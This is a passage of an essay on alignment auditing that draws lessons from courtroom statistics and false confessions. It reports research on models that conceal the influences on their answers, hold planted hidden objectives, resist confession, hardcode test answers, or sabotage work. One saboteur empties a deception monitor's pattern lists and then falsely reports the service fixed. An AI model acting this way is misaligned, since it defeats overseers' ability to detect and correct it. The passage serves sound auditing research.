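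People also give false reasons without meaning to. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all denied it. The Supreme Court allowed for honest error in *Hicks*. Justice Antonin Scalia called it absurd to treat a company as a liar whenever a court disbelieves its reason, since the company often has to rely on a junior employee's account of that employee's own state of mind.

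So people and models differ only in degree, but the difference matters a lot to the inference. If models often give inaccurate explanations when they have nothing to hide, a false explanation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of concealment. An auditor who wants to fix a biased screening model may only need to know that its explanation is wrong, but one who suspects a hidden objective needs to know more.

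An auditor can look for concealment by comparing how often a model discloses different kinds of influence. A model that lacks information about what affected it should omit innocent and embarrassing influences about equally often, while a model that conceals things should omit the embarrassing ones more. Chen and colleagues' results are mixed. Some of their hints presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned those hints 41% of the time, more than its average of 25%, while R1 mentioned them 19% of the time, about half its average. R1's pattern fits concealment better than Claude's, although the kinds of hint also differed in how noticeable they were.

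An auditor can also check whether a model's private reasoning conflicts with its answer to the user. If the two give different causes, the model had the information that its answer left out. The auditor should still use reruns to test whether the privately stated cause is the real one. Reruns confirmed this for Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts.

### Why courts want more than a confession

A confession is direct evidence, and jurors find it very persuasive. But courts have long known that people confess to things they didn't do. In 1660 William Harrison, a steward in the English town of Chipping Campden, disappeared. His servant John Perry told the magistrates that his own mother and brother had killed Harrison in a robbery that Perry had helped to arrange. The authorities hanged all three, but Harrison came home two years later.

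Partly for this reason, American courts generally won't convict someone on a confession made to investigators unless other evidence supports it. In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court required independent evidence that tends to show the statement is trustworthy. That evidence doesn't have to prove the whole crime by itself.

Some people confess falsely to get attention or protect someone. Others give in to end an interrogation, and a few come to believe that they are guilty. The psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel produced such false beliefs in a 1996 experiment. They told students typing at a computer not to touch the ALT key because that would crash it. The computer then crashed by design, and the experimenter accused each student of pressing the key. Although none of them had, 69% signed a confession and 28% came to believe they had done it. When the students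 had to type fast and a supposed witness claimed to have seen them press the key, all of them signed.

Detail does not necessarily make a confession more reliable. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 40 people who had confessed to crimes but were later cleared by DNA tests. Nearly all of their confessions contained accurate details that the police said only the criminal could have known. The police had most likely revealed these details during questioning.

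An auditor who questions a model can make the same mistake. Models tend to go along with the people who question them, and a leading prompt can supply both the accusation and the details. A confession is more convincing if it contains a specific detail that the auditor did not know and can check, such as an email address that the auditor then finds in the logs.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

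Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make models more willing to confess. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a correct answer and a false one, giving 770 short training examples. In each example, the model gives its answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the examples involves a hidden objective.

They trained GPT-4.1 on these examples and gave it four long tasks, each with a secret second goal in its instructions. In one task, the model tutored a user and had to get the user to provide an email address. In another, it planned a day trip and had to secretly share the user's location with an outsider. They also instructed the model to keep the goal confidential. In control runs, it had only the ordinary task. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

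They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of confessions that are true) with recall (the share of hidden goals that the model admits to):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The trained model averaged 0.98 out of a perfect score of 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it denied having a hidden goal every time. When the researchers asked further questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

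The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of control runs. Its F1 of 0.98 then implies that it admitted about 97% of its hidden goals, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 97. If 1 model in 100 had a hidden objective, a confession would raise the probability that a given model had one to about 50%. That is much stronger evidence than the flag in the earlier example, but it would still need corroboration.

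The researchers asked the same general questions in every task, so they could not have fed the model the details it revealed. They also gave it an innocent cover story to tell if it let slip that it had a second goal. In three of the four tasks, the cover story didn't reduce the share of true details the model disclosed.

In a cruder method, the researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4, without any special training, to begin its answer with words like "My secret objective is", and it revealed every detail in all four tasks. But when it also had a cover story, it mentioned that story in at least 97% of interrogations and often added invented details. Its disclosure of true details also fell by 40–48% in three tasks. Forcing a model to start a confession makes it produce one, much as pressure does with people, but the auditor then has to work out which parts are true.

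### How far the result generalizes

The training seems to teach the model to report what it believes. Li and colleagues tested this with difficult questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to label its answers true or false according to the facts, and another to label them according to what it appeared to believe. The first version mostly stopped disclosing hidden goals, while the second kept much of the effect. So the method may help when a model knows its goal and won't disclose it. It is unlikely to help with the models in the hint studies if they had no information about what changed their answers.

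A less flattering explanation is that the training made the model less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the original model followed the developer 72% of the time and the trained one 61%. The order to keep the goal secret was in the developer's instructions, so a less obedient model would break it more often. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause. A drop of 11 percentage points seems too small to explain a change from no confessions to almost complete disclosure.

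The more serious limitation is that the goals were written in the prompt. The model only had to repeat text it could still read, and an auditor with the same prompt could have read it too. A goal acquired in training has no such text, and the model may pursue it without being able to describe it. The model also had no strong reason of its own to keep the goal secret, so this was an easier test than those in which other researchers trained models specifically not to confess.

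The control runs were also easier than a real investigation because the innocent models had an ordinary task and nothing to explain. Kassin and Kiechel's students confessed falsely after something had gone wrong and somebody had blamed them. The comparable test would be to question a model that had accidentally deleted a file in a way that looked like sabotage, and count how often it falsely confessed to planning the deletion.

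Even a true confession of a goal doesn't prove what the model did. The model achieved its hidden goal in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and the trained version disclosed its instructions whether or not it had carried them out. If a model admits it meant to share a user's location, the auditor still has to check the log of outgoing messages to find out whether it did.

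## Searching for an objective nobody has named

A criminal trial starts from a charge. In the United States, the Sixth Amendment entitles defendants to know the charge, and the jury decides whether the evidence proves it. Police usually start from something definite too, such as a body or an empty safe. An alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has objectives its developer didn't intend, may start without an accusation or a suspicious act. The auditor then has to think of possible objectives as well as test for them.

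Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has some hidden objective. If the auditor has two equally likely candidates, each starts at 1 in 20, and evidence for one of them needs a likelihood ratio above 19 to make it more likely than not. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, each starts at 1 in 10,000, and the ratio has to be about 10,000. If the auditor never thinks of the true objective, they won't work out how well the evidence fits it.

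Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, shows how much a specific charge helps. Amram secretly instructed a model to want to harm the user, but to act helpfully because it had no opportunity. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Its answers looked ordinary, and Amram filtered out any that did not. A second model, which had been through pre-training only, then scored each answer *x* under two descriptions of the assistant, A and B:

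score = log P(*x* | A) − log P(*x* | B).

This score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the scores of several answers can be added. With 30 answers from each model, the total was higher for the secretly harmful model than for an ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when it was shown the same answers and asked which instructions had produced them.

The method was less accurate when it had more instructions to choose from. Given six possible instructions, it picked the right one 56% of the time using 30 answers, compared with 17% for guessing. It also failed when the description was vague. A description saying only that the assistant had a hidden intention matched the harmful model's answers well, but it matched the answers of a model openly told to love owls even better, so the method was mostly detecting that a model had some special instruction. Amram's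 intentions were also written in the prompt, and an intention acquired in training may affect a model's answers differently.

Other research in 2026 found that auditors detect a secret loyalty better when told whom it might favor.

Some developers' audits start from a list of suspected behaviors, as a trial starts from a list of charges. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tested for four behaviors, including tampering with an evaluation, in 16 scenarios. Such an audit can give fairly clear answers about those four, but it isn't designed to find others. Even a score of zero can be misleading. Several comparison models never tried to copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown because they failed to detect that it would interrupt their work.

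### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an open-ended search at Anthropic. One group gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

The objective involved reward models. A reward model learns to imitate human ratings and then scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. If it makes systematic mistakes, the language model can learn to exploit them. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The researchers trained it in as follows:

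1. They trained the model on invented documents, such as memos and paper abstracts, about 52 errors in reward models. Many of the documents cited a fictional Oxford study. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, however unsuitable, and another was a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor.
2. They used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the errors.
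3. They trained it to resist questions about its objective. One of the 52 errors helped with this, because it said that reward models punish any admission that flawed training had affected an answer.

The researchers then had to check that they had planted a general objective. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model also exploited the other five errors. It also exploited new errors described in news articles in its prompt, and did so more than it followed biases that the articles attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians.

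The teams were to spend about a day looking for anything concerning. The organizers would then point out one odd behavior, a habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask for its cause and related behaviors. To win, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Time to discovery |
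|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A feature inside the model | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviors, then a feature inside the model | 11 hours (31 person-hours) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings and keyword searches | 6 hours (10 person-hours) |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Never found it | More than 14 hours (more than 70 person-hours) |

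A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. Researchers look at the training passages that activate a feature most to work out what it represents.

One researcher made Team 1's discovery. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors," went through almost 200 of the most active features, and found one that led to the invented documents. The organizers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but this researcher was in New York and finished before most of the others, in California, had woken up. The organizers therefore made the others into Team 2.

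Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviors. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then looked at similar features. One of these led the team to a few training transcripts in which the organizers had accidentally left a label for the model's hidden notes. The team uncovered more odd behaviors by starting the model's answers with that label. It then put a list of these behaviors into a prompt, and a feature for errors in reward models was among the most active.

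Team 3 forced the model to begin its answers with a private note about what it should remember not to mention. In hundreds of samples, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, turned up one of the invented documents. The team was lucky that the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the name.

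Only 1 in 10,000 documents in the main collection the teams received was invented. But once a team found one, it could get the rest of the list by searching the data or asking the model.

Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors and never found their cause, though it came close at times. When the team asked the model how sycophantic it was, meaning how inclined to tell people what they want to hear, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 on average. But the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each behavior in directly. Looking at the training data would have ruled that out. The model would also describe all 52 errors to anyone who asked about the Oxford study, but Team 4 didn't know to ask about it.

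The game is better evidence for the value of training data than for the value of looking inside a model. Team 3 had the weights but only queried the model, as Team 4 did. Unlike Team 4, it also had the training data. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary text-search program, given Team 1's sentence, ranked an invented document 20th among its results without using the audited model. Sparse autoencoders did work on some inputs where text search failed, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe. Because there were only four teams, of different sizes, the hours in the table are a poor guide to which method is best.

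The model often added facts such as an element's atomic number because it had learned that reward models gave higher scores to responses containing them. Some teams followed a false lead and searched these facts for coded messages. The facts were real evidence of the objective, but the teams were testing the wrong explanation for them.

### Repeating the experiment on an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released the model for others to study. The objective was harder to uncover than in the original model. There, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the errors when the model was asked to write the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% did when it was asked to continue a passage about "the assistant". After the new model was trained not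 to confess, both methods almost never worked on it, and neither did an automated questioner that already knew the secret.

The researchers then looked inside the model and found that one of its 20 most active features responded when the model recommended films, used needless decimal places or exploited other supposed errors, and also when it read the invented documents. The result looks promising, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and didn't run an auditing game. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have dismissed it as a chemistry feature.

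### Fourteen behaviors and thirteen sets of tools

People can't play the same auditing game twice, so for *AuditBench* Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors, two methods of instilling the behavior (example conversations or documents describing it), and two kinds of training against confessing it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and made up to ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess captured the planted behavior.

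| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions with forced openings to the answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

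The three best tools need only black-box access, apart from control over how the prompt is formatted. With each tool, a second model writes a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent gets all the results. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. So the gain came from trying many different prompts.

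One planted behavior shows why variety helps. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, so an agent that never claims to work at Anthropic won't see the behavior. But when a tool made the model invent users, some of them said they worked there, as users in its training had. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models with this tool, but rarely with ordinary chat.

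Success rates varied widely between models. Those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession were the easiest, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. The average was 22.2% for those trained on conversations and given the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar difference for a method that analyzes how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on conversations.

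### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to help the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent barely used them. In two thirds of the runs where it had a tool for making the model continue a text, the agent never used it.

Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model toward honesty often produced false confessions, in which the model admitted to misalignment it didn't have, and the agent pursued them. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve sabotage and similar dangers. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation.

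In other runs, the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model became far more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this, but agents attributed it to sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the inputs and outputs of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In both cases, someone who already suspected the behavior would probably have recognized the evidence immediately.

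A good tool can therefore add little to an audit if its user can't think of the right explanation. Better agents may have less trouble with this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and well behind the best models of late 2026.

*AuditBench* can't show how often the agent would accuse an innocent model, because all 56 models had a planted behavior. The agent was told this, and told to keep looking even if it felt certain. It also had ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. So the 58% is the chance that a list of ten guesses includes the right answer when there is something to find. Without a false positive rate, nobody can turn it into a likelihood ratio for an accusation against a real model.

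### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

Anthropic uses Claude to help develop new versions of Claude, so a model that meant to sabotage the company would have plenty of opportunities. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch such a model. Unlike *AuditBench*, the experiment included innocent models.

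They trained three saboteurs and two benign models. One saboteur learned from examples of sabotage meant to do as much damage as possible, while the other two learned mostly from subtler examples. None was trained to evade an audit. In one test, the most destructive of them had to fix a crashing program that watched other models for deception and self-preservation. It emptied the lists of patterns that the program searched for, then reported that the service was working again.

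Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, with a summary report and average scores for each model. A researcher who normally works on these audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, estimating the chance of sabotage at above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Petri's reports and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur. The researcher caught the other two by reading the individual conversations that Petri had scored as most worrying. In these, both models plainly committed sabotage and even wrote that they intended to. Petri had almost always flagged such conversations correctly, but that information was lost when its reports and averages combined thousands of conversations.

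Averaging could hide rare misconduct. Suppose 10 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 2. The ten raise the model's average by only 0.04. An auditor looking for rare sabotage shouldn't judge a model by its average score, just as courts don't judge a bank robber by his behavior on an average day.

Both benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version. But an auditor who compared models with the released version would also have accused both benign models.

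The researcher didn't wrongly accuse either benign model, but two models are too few to estimate a false positive rate. Someone who accused half of all benign models would still clear two in a row a quarter of the time. The researcher also knew what offense to look for, so the task was closer to picking suspects from a line-up than to Team 4's search. These saboteurs also sometimes acted openly. If a model instead did slightly poor work that looked like honest error, there might be no single conversation that incriminated it. An auditor would have to compare its performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues say their automated auditor has not yet done effectively.

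### Are planted objectives a fair test?

All these experiments use planted objectives, and one objection is that these are too easy to find. The three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment had, in effect, found a memo setting out the motive, because the training documents spelled out the objective. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that ordinary training may never state an objective anywhere.

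How well auditing tools work can also depend on how the model was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian dishes whenever food came up, into small models in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four tools for reading a model's internal activity. The tools' success varied greatly with the training method. They often did worse when the researchers blended the quirk into the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real quirk might arise, and usually did much worse on models that had picked up the quirk from another model's outputs.

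But planting an objective can also make it harder to find. Researchers often train these models to deny having the objective, while a bad habit that arises by accident may come with no such training. Planting can damage the model too. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models trained to follow a hidden rule about which cars to buy and to answer only yes or no. When asked to explain a decision, one of them gave no reasons. An undamaged model with the same rule might have offered some, true or false, for an auditor to test. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the more general knowledge a model had kept, the easier its quirk was to read with one of the tools (correlation 0.76).

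More realistic models can be harder or easier to audit, depending on what makes them realistic and which tool the auditor uses. Success rates on planted objectives are therefore a poor estimate of the chance of catching a real one. They are more useful for comparing tools, but even the ranking may not hold for real objectives, since the best tools in *AuditBench* lost nearly all their advantage on its hardest models.

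Many of the original models in *AuditBench* also had a behavior that nobody meant to plant. After answering, they went on to write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues had another model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for unintended behavior, and this behavior turned up in about a fifth of a sample. They traced it to training examples that mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer, then corrected the data and retrained the affected models. This fault was much simpler than a hidden objective, and anyone reading the transcripts could have seen it. The scan also flagged other strange behaviors, but the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce them in about 17,000 further samples.

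## Wrongful findings in court and the errors behind them

An auditor who finds several odd behaviors in one model may be tempted to multiply their probabilities and conclude that the combination is very unlikely to be innocent. A Los Angeles prosecutor argued this way in 1964.

### Rare evidence and the probability of innocence

Juanita Brooks was walking home through an alley when someone pushed her to the ground and took her purse. She saw a young blond woman running away. A neighbor saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache. The police arrested a married couple, Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fit the descriptions. Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbor had been unsure about Malcolm at a police lineup.

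The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested a frequency for each feature.

| Feature | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a mustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
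| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both defendants.

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction and called the "trial by mathematics" a miscarriage of justice. Janet had not appealed. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of his frequencies, and the features were not independent. Most men with beards also have mustaches, so multiplying 1/4 by 1/10 counts nearly the same fact twice.

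The prosecutor would have been wrong even if his arithmetic had been right. At best, 1 in 12 million was the probability that a randomly chosen couple would fit the description, but he treated it as the probability that the Collinses were innocent. This mistake, called the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the probability that the accused is innocent, given the evidence. The two can be very different, just as nearly all dogs have four legs but most four-legged animals aren't dogs.

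If 2 million couples could have been near the alley and nothing else distinguished them, the odds against the Collinses' guilt start at about 2 million to 1. If the guilty couple certainly fit the description, the match has a likelihood ratio of 12 million, which brings the odds to 6 to 1 in favor of guilt. The probability of innocence is then about 14%, even on the prosecutor's figures.

The court made a similar point in an appendix. If there were 12 million possible couples and at least one fit the description, the probability that another did too would be

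(e − 2)/(e − 1) ≈ 42%.

That is a lot of couples for Los Angeles. With 2 million couples, the figure falls to about 8%, so the court's example favored the defense. But 8% is still far higher than 1 in 12 million.

### Two deaths in one family

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her son Christopher at 11 weeks old in 1996 and her son Harry at 8 weeks old in 1998. At her trial for murdering them, the pediatrician Roy Meadow testified about sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, in which a baby dies and doctors can't find the cause. He accepted a risk of 1 in 8,543 for one cot death in a family like the Clarks, with no smokers, a wage earner and a mother over 26. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths. In 1999 the jury convicted Clark by 10 votes to 2.

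The correct formula is

P(two cot deaths) = P(first) × P(second, given the first).

Squaring the risk of one cot death is right only if a first death doesn't change the risk to the next child. But siblings share genes and a home, so an unknown cause of the first death may also threaten the second child. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid and said that the error almost certainly counted against Clark.

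The mathematician Ray Hill estimated that siblings of a child who died of cot death are 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die the same way, according to Plus' *Beyond reasonable doubt*. This makes the risk of a second death roughly 1 in 100. For the Clarks, the probability of two cot deaths would then be 1/8,543 × 1/100, or about 1 in 854,000, which is 85 times Meadow's figure. Hill's estimate implies about five double cot deaths a year in England and Wales, whereas Meadow had told the jury to expect one every hundred years. A cot-death charity heard of only one or two a year, so Hill's estimate may be too high, but it is much closer to the charity's count than Meadow's.

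The other explanation, that a mother murdered two babies, is also rare. Philip Dawid, in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, applied Meadow's method to murder. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, officials later classified 14 as having been murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders. So by Meadow's own method,

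P(two cot deaths) / P(two murders) = 2,152 million / 73 million ≈ 29.

Squaring the probabilities of a single cot death and a single murder would make two cot deaths 29 times as likely as two murders, before considering the medical evidence. Dawid didn't offer this as a real estimate, because squaring is just as wrong for murder. A parent who has killed one baby is much more likely than other parents to kill another. Better evidence comes from a study that followed families after an unexplained infant death. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* reported that the study found 18 families with two cot deaths and two with probable double homicides, a ratio of 9 to 1. This ratio depends on investigators having classified the deaths correctly. If it is right, the medical evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 9 to make murder more likely than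 not, and 171 to make it 95% probable.

When Clark first appealed, in 2000, the judges thought the exact figure hardly mattered because everyone agreed that double cot deaths were very rare. But the figure matters a great deal when the alternative explanation is also very rare. In *R v Clark* (2003), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions as unsafe, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed tests that found potentially lethal bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid. The judges added that they would probably have allowed the appeal on the statistics alone.

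An auditor could make both of these mistakes with a model that flatters users, never criticizes its developer and rarely questions instructions. If 1 in 20 ordinary models has each trait, multiplying gives 1 in 8,000 for all three. But a developer that rewarded agreeable answers might have produced all three at once. The auditor should count how many ordinary models have all three traits, then estimate how many models with a hidden objective do. If the figures are 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the likelihood ratio is only 5, and the auditor must still consider how common hidden objectives are.

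### Choosing the pattern after seeing the data

The prosecution also gave Clark's jury a list of similarities between the deaths. The babies were about the same age when they died, and she had been alone with each of them. Her husband was out on the night Christopher died and due to travel the day after Harry died. The Court of Appeal found nearly all of this insignificant. Babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks, and they spend much of that time alone with their mothers. Any two deaths in a family will have things in common when someone compares them afterwards.

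Random events also form clusters. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of 1,000 events scattered at random over a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more is less than 1%, but the chance that some day does is more than 93%. Someone who picks the busiest day and then calculates the chance of that day being so busy will find something suspicious almost every year.

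Dutch investigators made this mistake with Lucia de Berk, a nurse in The Hague. When a child in her care died suddenly in 2001, hospital officials searched for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. The investigation then spread to hospitals where she had worked before. The table shows the data the trial court received, as given in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010).

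| | Children's hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents on her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, calculated for each ward how likely a nurse with her number of shifts was to be present at that many incidents or more, if incidents fell on shifts at random. For the children's hospital the answer was 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the incidents there were what had drawn attention to her. He then multiplied the results for the three wards:

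1/335,000 × 1/73 × 1/14 ≈ 1/342 million.

In 2003 the court sentenced de Berk to life in prison. In 2004 an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders.

### Recalculating 1 in 342 million

Multiplying the three results was a mistake, because the product gets smaller with every ward a nurse works on, even if nothing unusual happens. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, point out that a nurse with average luck on 100 wards would appear to have beaten astronomical odds. Two of them had testified for the defense. A standard correction, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, asks how often three independent probabilities would have a product as small as *P* by chance:

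combined probability = *P* × [1 − ln *P* + (ln *P*)²/2].

For a nurse with average luck on three wards, *P* is 1/8 and the combined probability is about 66%. For Elffers's figure, the combined probability is about 1 in 1.6 million, so correcting the multiplication still leaves a very small probability. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) says that Fisher's method would have given 1 in 1,000 on the same data, but Elffers's three results don't produce that number.

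The assumption that every nurse has the same chance of an incident makes a much bigger difference. It is the nurse who decides when to call a doctor, and a call can turn an event into a recorded incident. Nurses also work different shifts, and patients die more often at some times of day than at others. In their 2010 article, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong gave each nurse a different underlying rate of incidents. An average nurse working de Berk's 201 shifts would see *m* = 3.13 incidents. In their model, the chance of seeing 14 or more is

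(*m*/(1 + *m*))¹⁴ = (3.13/4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 1/49.

If all nurses have the same rate, the same combined data give about 1 in 3.8 million. The paper calls the variation in its model modest, but it is quite large. If we pick two nurses at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. Nobody had measured how much nurses really vary, so the figure of 1 in 49 is not a firm estimate either. But the two figures show that the answer depended almost entirely on how much nurses were assumed to vary.

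Elffers's correction for 27 nurses was also arbitrary, because a cluster of deaths on any ward in the country might have started an investigation. If the Netherlands had 200,000 nurses with similar shifts, multiplying by 200,000 instead of 27 would turn 1 in 9 million into 1 in 45.

The data also had flaws that no formula could have repaired. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew she was the suspect. One incident attributed to her had happened while she was on vacation. Some medical experts called a death suspicious partly because she had been present. Suppose 30 patients die naturally, 10 of them on a suspect's shifts. If doctors label 5 of those 10 deaths suspicious, but only 5 of the other 20, the suspect will have been present at half of the suspicious deaths but only a third of all deaths.

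The judges in de Berk's appeal said that statistical calculations had played no part in their verdict. But the belief that her presence could not be a coincidence had already shaped the medical evidence they relied on. After new medical evidence emerged, a court retried her in 2010 and acquitted her.

### How to investigate a suspicious cluster

Green and colleagues recommend following up a cluster by looking for separate evidence of wrongdoing. For example, doctors first became concerned about the English physician Harold Shipman because so many of his patients died, and he turned out to be a murderer. Investigators later found that he had altered medical records and that someone had changed patients' wills to benefit him. If a careful search finds no such evidence where it should exist, that counts in favor of innocence.

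They also recommend that pathologists decide whether a death is suspicious before learning whether the suspect was on duty. Experts from outside the hospital should draw up the list of possible causes, because managers may prefer to blame one bad nurse than their own staffing decisions. In one English ward for newborns, deaths began to rise when the hospital changed its milk formula supplier. The accused may not know of such causes, and de Berk couldn't explain the deaths when judges asked her to.

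Because auditors can rerun a model, they can check a suspicious pattern against new data. If a model gives bad advice about a rival company's products in eight of eight transcripts, the auditor can write down a definition of bad advice, generate several hundred new answers about many companies, and have someone grade them with the company names hidden. The eight original transcripts should not count in the final test. The auditor also needs to report how many patterns they looked for. If someone uses membership inference to test 1,000 novels the developer never used, and the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of flagging at least one.

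### Matching without a known error rate

Blinding doesn't help if the examiner's method is unreliable. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope, looking at features such as color and thickness. They had no good data on how often different people's hairs look alike.

At Santae Tribble's 1980 trial for the murder of a Washington taxi driver, the jury heard that a hair in a stocking mask matched his. The prosecutor suggested there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that it was someone else's. In 2012, DNA tests showed that none of the 13 hairs from the mask was Tribble's and one came from a dog. A court declared him innocent that year.

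The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed old cases together with two defense organizations. In April 2015 they reported on 268 trials in which examiners had given hair testimony that helped the prosecution. In 257 of them (96%), the testimony went beyond what the science supported, for example by implying that a hair could have come from only one person. Thirty-three of those defendants had received death sentences, and nine had already been executed.

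The 96% is the share of trials with overstated testimony, not the share in which the hair came from someone else. A 2002 study by FBI scientists is better evidence about the matches. It found that DNA testing contradicted 9 of 80 microscopic matches, or 11%. That is a share of the matches, whereas a false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different people's hairs that were called matches. If police had submitted hairs from more innocent suspects, a larger share of the matches would have been wrong.

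### Testing examiners on known answers

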